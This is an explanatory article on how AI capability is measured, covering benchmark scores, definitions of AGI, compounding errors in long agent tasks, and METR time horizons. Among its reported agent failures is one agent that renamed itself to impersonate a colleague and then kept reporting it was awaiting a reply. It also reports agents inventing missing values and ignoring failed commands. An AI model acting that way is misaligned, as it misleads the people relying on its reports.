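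FrontierMath tests mathematics in depth, with problems that research mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level, which leaves almost no room for improvement. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* also reports this score. No equivalent human score exists, though a number theorist would probably struggle with many problems from other branches of mathematics. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, so solving one is different from proving a new theorem.

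Different models lead on different tests. Opus leads on HLE-Diamond, but Astra outscores it on 40 research-level physics questions, 72% to 61%. Six different models hold the top places across the nine tests that Artificial Analysis combines in its index.

### What the marks leave out

An examiner who writes a short question with a fixed answer has to know the answer in advance and include everything the candidate needs to reach it. The candidate only has to know the subject and reason for a while. For example, a tax examination might ask how much of the gain on a flat is taxable, and state when the owner bought it, let it and lived in it. A real client may not mention that she ever lived there, so the adviser has to think of asking. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* acknowledges that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but wouldn't by itself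 suggest that a model can do research on its own.

HLE-Diamond also has few questions on each subject, about ten if it covers the same hundred subjects as the original. With ten questions, a model that can answer 68% of all possible questions in a subject could easily score 50% or 80% by luck, because the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The total score is fairly precise, but the standard requires success in every subject, and the scores for single subjects are too imprecise to show that.

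Contamination makes scores too high. It occurs when a model's training data include the questions of a test, or close copies of them. Faulty questions usually make scores too low, because a model that gives the right answer gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Suppose a model can really answer a share *a* of the questions, has seen a share *c* of them with their official answers, and faces a paper on which a share *f* of the official answers are wrong. If it repeats every official answer it has seen, and never hits on a wrong one by accident, then

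score = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)*a*

Suppose *a*, the share of questions the model can answer without having seen them, is 60%. The model scores 68% if it has already seen a fifth of the questions with their official answers, 54% if a tenth of the official answers are wrong, and 63% if both are true. The last score is close to 60% only because the two errors nearly cancel. Someone who knew everything would score 90% on the test with wrong official answers, so a model that scored 97% would probably have seen those answers.

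The way the organisers selected questions for Humanity's Last Exam may have made faults more common. They kept questions that models appeared to fail, and a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the official answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked a problematic subset of the questions and found that most were well posed, but only about half of the answers were fully valid. More of the written explanations were invalid than valid. The rate of faults in the whole examination is presumably lower.

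Scale Labs paid people to report errors in its questions and removed the questions they correctly flagged. It also looked for questions that a web search could answer by finding those a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, and checked each by hand. It keeps a private set of questions as well, since a model that does much better on the public ones has probably trained on them. Private sets are becoming more common, and 60% of Artificial Analysis' index now uses private questions or answers. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions have been public for years, so its scores are less trustworthy, but contamination would have to be severe to explain the whole gap between 65% and more than 90%.

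### Ten abilities

Testing every subject is impossible, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested the abilities people use to learn and work in any subject. They took these abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

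In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI using ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. A system that scores 100 matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten and counts as AGI. For each narrow ability, they describe tasks, such as recalling a story from the day before or mentally rotating a shape, and anyone can check whether a system can do them. These are their results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

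| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Discovering rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All tasks |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination, some kinds of fluency |
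| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, quality of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, moving a pointer |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Researchers call this a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, though researchers disagree about whether to test memory without the tools models normally use.

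These results are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a full profile of a later model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only these two results, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its scores from the same table. The 57% is therefore from a model more than a year old and is not a score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

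Even a perfect total score wouldn't show that a model has mastered every subject. The ten abilities include general knowledge, but only what most well-educated people have met, and the tests cover only some of it. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's fuller list of sixteen broad abilities, in *A minimal dynamical model*, includes domain-specific knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left that out because they wanted to define a human-level mind, not the combined expertise of an economy. Their definition is therefore much better suited to comparing a model with one educated person than with every specialist.

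*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also argues that nobody can drop an inconvenient ability after seeing how a model does, because psychologists fixed the list before the dispute about AI began. But it adds that the definition measures how much of the list a system covers and doesn't require the system to cope with new conditions.

Tests made for people may also measure something different in machines. People who do well in one ability tend to do well in the others, but *A Definition of AGI* found that GPT-5's abilities were uneven. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires. The ranking didn't match how the models behaved on related tasks, and models that appeared more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to appear less so on the tasks.

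### An average or the weakest ability?

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes combining the scores differently instead.

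He uses the generalised mean. If *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> are the scores, each between 0 and 1, then

*M*<sub>p</sub> = [ (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n* ]<sup>1/p</sup>

The exponent *p*, which here no longer means the required reliability, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. When *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

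For *p* = ½, we average the square roots of GPT-5's ten scores and square the result. The roots add up to 7.005, so their average is 0.7005 and its square is 0.49. The geometric mean uses the product of the scores. One score is zero, so the mean is zero whatever the other nine are. The last column of the table shows the results if GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage and its other scores were unchanged.

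| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| *p* = ½ | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The same modest improvement adds 3 points under one rule and 54 under another. To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

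AGI<sub>AUC</sub> = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> *M*<sub>p</sub> d*p*

On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The GPT-5 figure is based on a total of 58%, but the published profile adds up to 57%, which gives 23%.

Fourati replaces a zero score with 0.000001 so that it doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero. He treats this as a technical detail, but the choice of value greatly affects the result. With his value, GPT-5's geometric mean is 15%. With 0.01, which is still only 1% of human level, it is 39%, and the combined measure rises from 23% to 36%. No test of memory could distinguish between the two values, so the 24% is much less exact than it looks.

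Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, better than 58% does. But percentages on two different tests can be close by coincidence. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% on those puzzles, according to the company figures that Buntz collected. With Fourati's replacement for zeros, a system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would have a geometric mean of only 25%, so a model can improve a lot at puzzles while its coherence score hardly changes.

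Because the standard covers any subject, a model has to be judged by its lowest score rather than its average. The lowest score is a poor measure of progress, however, since GPT-5's lowest score would have stayed at zero unless its memory improved. A developer comparing this year's model with last year's can reasonably use an average.

The rule should apply to subjects, though, not to abilities. Someone who can't hear which of two notes is higher would score zero for musical judgement but could still be an excellent tax adviser. The weakest ability matters only in subjects that need it. Applying the rule to subjects also deals with the problem that dividing abilities more finely makes zeros more likely. In Fourati's appendix, GPT-5's hearing score falls from about 60% to almost zero when he takes the geometric mean of its five components, three of which are zero. That would matter little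 in tax advice. Long-term memory matters more widely, because almost every job that lasts for months needs it.

### Coffee mugs and neon signs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study that appeared on 24 November, is the best evidence from 2026 that models fail at simple tasks. It contains 544 prompts that most people should be able to answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong.

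The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the same five models average 85.8% when they have to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Small error rates add up under this rule, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

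Across the 18 models in the study, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helps far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the difficulty is seeing the picture correctly.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. They let a prompt start a family of prompts only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the mistake would look absurd. The study therefore doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But if adults almost never get these questions wrong, as the researchers assumed when designing the study, the best models are still slightly less reliable than adults at looking at pictures.

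Older results point to the same weakness. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, where people average 88.9%. GPT-4o had scored 43.8% a little over a year earlier. GPT-5 also scored below the human average on MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are as it moves through a space. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

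On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, the leading models did worse than most people when given the problems as images. When they got the same problems as text, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they beat most people. The models could evidently work out the pattern once the shapes were described to them.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, and SPACE scores were rising fast enough that later models may already have caught up with people on that test. But the errors in Humanity's First Exam show that the problem remained in November 2026. It affects any subject where the evidence is a picture, from an engineer's drawings to the scanned receipts a client sends to a tax adviser.

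## Why can a model know a subject and still fail at a long task in it?

A model could pass every accountancy exam and still produce a bad set of accounts, because exam questions state what matters and in a long task the model has to work that out itself. It may lack an ability that the exams didn't test, or it may have every ability it needs but make one small mistake that nobody corrects.

### Reconciling a year of accounts

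Suppose a small company asks a model to reconcile last year's accounts, which contain about a thousand transactions. The model has to compare the ledger, the company's own record of money in and out, with twelve months of bank statements. It must explain every difference and correct the ledger where it is wrong.

In a long task, a model has to work out which of the things it knows applies. For example, a customer who owes £1,000 might pay £970. The missing £30 could be a discount for early payment, a bank charge, or money the customer still owes, and each belongs in a different place in the ledger. A good model can explain all three treatments if someone asks, but the bank statement shows only the payment, so the model has to notice the shortfall and find the invoice that explains it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on the failures of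 agents, describes a study in which models tended to invent a plausible value when an instruction omitted one they needed. A model with that habit would record the £30 as a discount without checking the invoice.

The model also has to plan. It should first check that the opening balance matches the previous year's closing balance, because an error there would carry into every later month. It should take the months in order, because a cheque written in January may not reach the bank until February. Planning gets harder when a plan must meet many conditions at once. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel itineraries, GPT-4 often met single conditions but produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and the best combination of a model with separate checking software reached about 65%. These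 results are old and current models presumably do better, but they show that a model can often meet individual conditions and still rarely meet all of them in one plan.

The model then has to carry out each step correctly. Most of the thousand steps are trivial, such as finding a payment, comparing the amounts and ticking both, but typing £540 for £450 once is enough to stop the accounts from balancing.

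The model also has to track the state of the work. In June, it needs to know that the £30 is still unexplained, which cheques haven't cleared, and whether it has already entered a correction it decided on in March. A large context window helps but isn't enough, because a model could have the whole ledger in its context and still enter the same correction twice. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can use at one time, and whether information persists between sessions. These can vary independently.

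Finally, the model has to notice and repair its errors. Accounts make some errors unusually easy to notice, because at the end of each month the ledger, adjusted for payments still on their way, has to agree with the bank. If the difference is £90, a bookkeeper looks for swapped digits, since swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. When she finds £450 entered as £540, she corrects it, along with anything she calculated from it. But if she records a new van as a repair, the ledger still agrees with the bank, and only someone who looks at the entry itself will see that the profit is wrong.

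### A small error rate over a thousand steps

The simplest model of failure ignores the differences between these abilities. Let *p* now be the probability that the model gets a single step right. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that a mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps

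Pr(success) = *p*<sup>n</sup>

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task 0.99<sup>100</sup> of the time, or about 37%. It almost never completes a 1,000-step task. To have even odds of completing 1,000 steps, it needs a success rate per step of 0.5<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 99.93%, which is one mistake in roughly 1,440 steps.

Yann LeCun based a well-known argument on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time, so in his view their errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Solving it for the number of steps at a success rate *s* gives

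*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. The second model would score less than one percentage point higher on an exam, although it can do tasks ten times as long.

Both calculations leave out repair. Suppose the model catches and corrects a share *r* of its mistakes before they affect anything else. A step then goes wrong for good only if the model makes a mistake and fails to repair it, so

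Pr(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]<sup>n</sup>

If the model gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

Measured repair rates are lower than that. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated desktop programs and websites. Without outside help, the agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in the desktop tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. In the website tasks, which used GPT-5, they repaired 32.8%. The table combines these rates with an invented accuracy of 99% per step, so it shows how much repair helps but doesn't predict how those models would do.

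| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 32.8% (GPT-5, websites) | 51% | 0.1% |
| 45.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop) | 58% | 0.4% |
| 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop) | 71% | 3% |
| 90% (assumed) | 90% | 37% |
| 99% (assumed) | 99% | 90% |

The formula omits two problems with repair. If a model that catches 90% of its mistakes also changes one right entry in a thousand to a wrong one, its success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%. Repairs can also come late. The agents in Duan and colleagues' study typically needed two or three steps to repair a mistake, but one repair took 78, and an agent can do a lot of work that relies on the mistake in that time.

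An uncorrected mistake usually ruins the task, but not always. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none, and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Repairing only some of the errors evidently did little good.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which models did not have to decide what knowledge to use or make a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model could go wrong only in carrying out a step or in keeping track of the state of the work, which here is the running total.

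The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, gave the correct total less than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes already in it might have caused this. The researchers tested these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones. When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When it contained more mistakes, the models, including the larger ones, made more new ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because a language model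 learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. In another test, models had to add a long list of numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, even the large ones could not get past about six additions. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. According to the formula, GPT-5's result requires about 99.99% accuracy per step.

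The study's discouraging results apply to models that answer without reasoning, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current language models can probably carry out very long sequences of simple steps. But every step in the experiment is of the same kind. In the accounts, the model has to recognise that the £30 is different from the hundreds of payments that match. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

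### Does the formula fit?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tests the *p*<sup>n</sup> formula most directly. Nine models attempted four kinds of task at up to five lengths, from 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. The tasks were to keep several account balances up to date, track a variable through a series of changes, apply edits to a short string in order, and follow a chain in which each link becomes visible only after the agent inspects the previous one. The *p*<sup>n</sup> curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

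Models did worst on the hidden chain. DeepSeek-V3 always reached the end of chains with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight links and 27% with sixteen. No model completed more than a third of the sixteen-link chains. Mittal concludes that agents are mathematically certain to collapse if a task is long enough.

This is true of the formula, but the data don't match it. Under the formula, accuracy per step stays constant, but in the long runs it fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. If DeepSeek-V3's accuracy per link were constant, a score of 67% over eight links would imply 82% over four and 45% over sixteen. Its actual scores start higher and fall faster. Chance may explain part of this, since the percentages appear to be based on only 15 attempts each.

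Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. Average accuracy is 61% per step, yet projected success is 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%, and 0.61<sup>100</sup> is practically zero. The printed figures may be averages of separate curves, raised by a few nearly perfect combinations of model and task. The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. The three proprietary ones are GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the study provides little evidence about how many links Claude Opus 5.5 could follow.

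Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the length of the text, using three of the four families. The models received the same operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full history, and at about the same rate with the single message. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps. But shortening the history also removed the model's own earlier working, so missing information may explain the faster decline. The rewritten histories in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that length alone does little harm, at least up to 100 short turns. A harness that trims the history to save money can make the agent less reliable.

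### Failures that aren't ignorance

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the HORIZON benchmark in April. HORIZON uses more realistic work on websites, operating systems and databases, as well as tasks for simulated robots. To lengthen a task, the researchers insert steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, or join several tasks into one. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent that needs fifty attempts at a simple task is still failing at a short task.

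GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 coped fairly well when tasks were first lengthened, then failed abruptly, very early for websites and later for databases and operating systems. If every step had the same independent chance *p* of success, the success rate over *n* steps would be *p*<sup>n</sup>, which falls fastest at the start. The models' success rates instead held up at first and then dropped, which suggests that longer tasks bring new difficulties as well as more chances to make a mistake.

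The researchers sorted the failures in more than 3,100 runs into seven categories, and a run can belong to several. The last column roughly matches the categories to the requirements in the accounts example.

| Category in HORIZON | Example | What the agent failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | Notice an error |
| Instruction | Asked for "churned users", the agent uses its own definition instead of the company's | Choose the right knowledge |
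| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table in a database has a column it needs | Choose the right knowledge |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete | Plan |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Told to buy only new goods, the agent later puts a refurbished item in the basket | Track the state of the work |
| History error accumulation | An early table includes deleted records, and every later total is too high | Repair an error |
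| Memory limitation | Earlier figures no longer fit in the context window | Track the state of the work |

None of the seven failures is a lack of subject knowledge. An agent that deletes the backup too early would probably explain, if asked, why that is a mistake. "Catastrophic forgetting" usually means that a network loses old skills when it trains on new material, but in HORIZON it means that the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context window.

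Planning errors, accumulated mistakes and other problems that arise during the run account for 72.5% of failures. Limits of the agent's design, such as its memory, account for the other 27.5%. A language model assigned these categories, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that larger models alone are unlikely to prevent these failures. They may be right, but results from two models from 2025 can't establish that.

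### Why errors cluster, and what repairs them

Chen, Wang and Qu call the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They describe coding agents whose runs show signs of trouble before they fail, which would not happen if errors were independent. They also found that long runs often either go well or derail completely, as in the simulated business Vending-Bench, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

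*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors cluster, using human-checked labels for each step of runs in software engineering and general command-line work. In software engineering, agents went wrong on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

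A false belief can produce this pattern, because every step that relies on it is wrong too. If the model decides in February that short payments are discounts, it will misread the next fifteen the same way. Some of the clustering may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since a model makes more mistakes throughout a hard task even if none causes another. But Sinha and colleagues' experiment with rewritten histories shows that one mistake can cause the next, at least in models that answer without reasoning.

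Clustering concentrates the same number of mistakes in fewer runs, so more runs have no mistakes and more have many. With the software figures, the long-run share of wrong steps, *w*, satisfies *w* = 0.030(1 − *w*) + 0.404*w*, so *w* is about 4.8%. An average run in that field has 28 steps. If 4.8% of steps went wrong independently, about 25% of runs of that length would contain no mistake. With the measured clustering, about 42% would.

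Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. In software tasks, agents failed to catch their first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed errors and passing tests confirmed fixes. In command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, though the tasks also differ in other ways. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their mistake in only about one run in seven.

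Agents sometimes ignore evidence that a mistake has been made. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence overall.

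One agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough to rescue 35 of the 95 runs. Most of the others failed because of a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

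How much a model's performance drops on longer tasks also depends on how the work is structured. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, with credit for partial success. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A plausible explanation is that an error in one document often leaves the others intact, whereas one bad change can break a whole program. Keeping accounts involves both kinds of work, since a model can match most invoices separately but has to carry each month's balance into the next.

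A separate checker can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in other agents' runs and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% without changing the agents. The method works when an agent can make several complete attempts and discard all but one, so it doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a letter to a client.

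Some work provides few such checks. A bookkeeper can discover a wrong sum by checking it against the monthly bank balance, but a tax adviser who gives bad advice in March may not find out until the tax office writes to the client the following year.

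## How long a task can the models finish?

The best-known measurements of how long a task models can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its latest reported figure, the best models of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. For an 80% success rate, the tasks must be much shorter. Both figures depend on how long people take to do the same tasks, and METR has mostly had to estimate those times for the longest tasks.

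### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Time Horizon 1.1, the set it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score all of them. Some of the shortest are questions about the syntax of a programming language. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two of the longer ones: speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes a programmer about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes about thirty.

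No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and hard enough for recent models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on a single scale based on how long each task takes a human.

To find those times, METR pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it pays are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the length is √(4 × 9), or six hours. Where METR has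 no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

METR then has an agent attempt each task several times, currently six. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original study. METR chooses the harness by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. Each run has a limit on time and text, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.

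The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

Pr(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *H*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>]

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. *H*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, because the chance is exactly one half when *t* = *H*<sub>50</sub>. The number *b* controls how steep the curve is. If *b* is large, the model completes almost every task shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. If *b* is small, success falls off slowly. The chance is 80% when (*t* / *H*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup> = ¼, so the 80% horizon is

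*H*<sub>80</sub> = *H*<sub>50</sub> × (¼)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

The horizon is the time a person needs to do a task, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so the horizon measures sustained performance better than a count of hours worked would. However, it covers few subjects.

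### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with its enlarged set of tasks. The table shows the estimates for five of those models, plus the figures Lee gives for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
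| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures would come out somewhat differently today.

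Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Since the start of 2024 it has grown faster, doubling every 109 days when measured on the old set of tasks and every 89 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

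In May, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, describes people on X asking whether AI was "taking off".

The warning was necessary because METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. With too few, the confidence interval becomes very wide. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about fourteen and a half hours, to eight or twenty hours.

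### The November update

METR published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which covers public models and the abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding.

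Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This is consistent with the earlier results. Opus 4.5 came out a little over nine months before Astra. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in that time is a 7.5-fold increase in the horizon, or about 2.9 doublings, one every 3.2 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had already estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best models. But his estimate isn't independent support, because he worked from an index of Anthropic's models, and projections of this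 kind rely on METR's earlier horizons.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months of the old trend. But it is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January, so it doesn't suggest that growth has sped up again this year. In April, Lee used a doubling time of six or seven months to project that models would complete week-long tasks in 2027, but they seem to have done so sooner.

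"About a working week" is a round figure, and the true value could be quite different. If the confidence interval had the same proportions as the one for Opus 4.6, an estimate of 40 hours would have a range of 17 to 220 hours. The longer tasks should have narrowed that range. But where METR has only estimated how long people need, the horizon could be wrong in a way that a confidence interval doesn't show.

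If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in the spring of 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about a year later. METR would have great difficulty checking either prediction, because it would need people to do tasks that long.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in 2025. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *H*<sub>50</sub>, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

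Pr(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*H*<sub>50</sub></sup>

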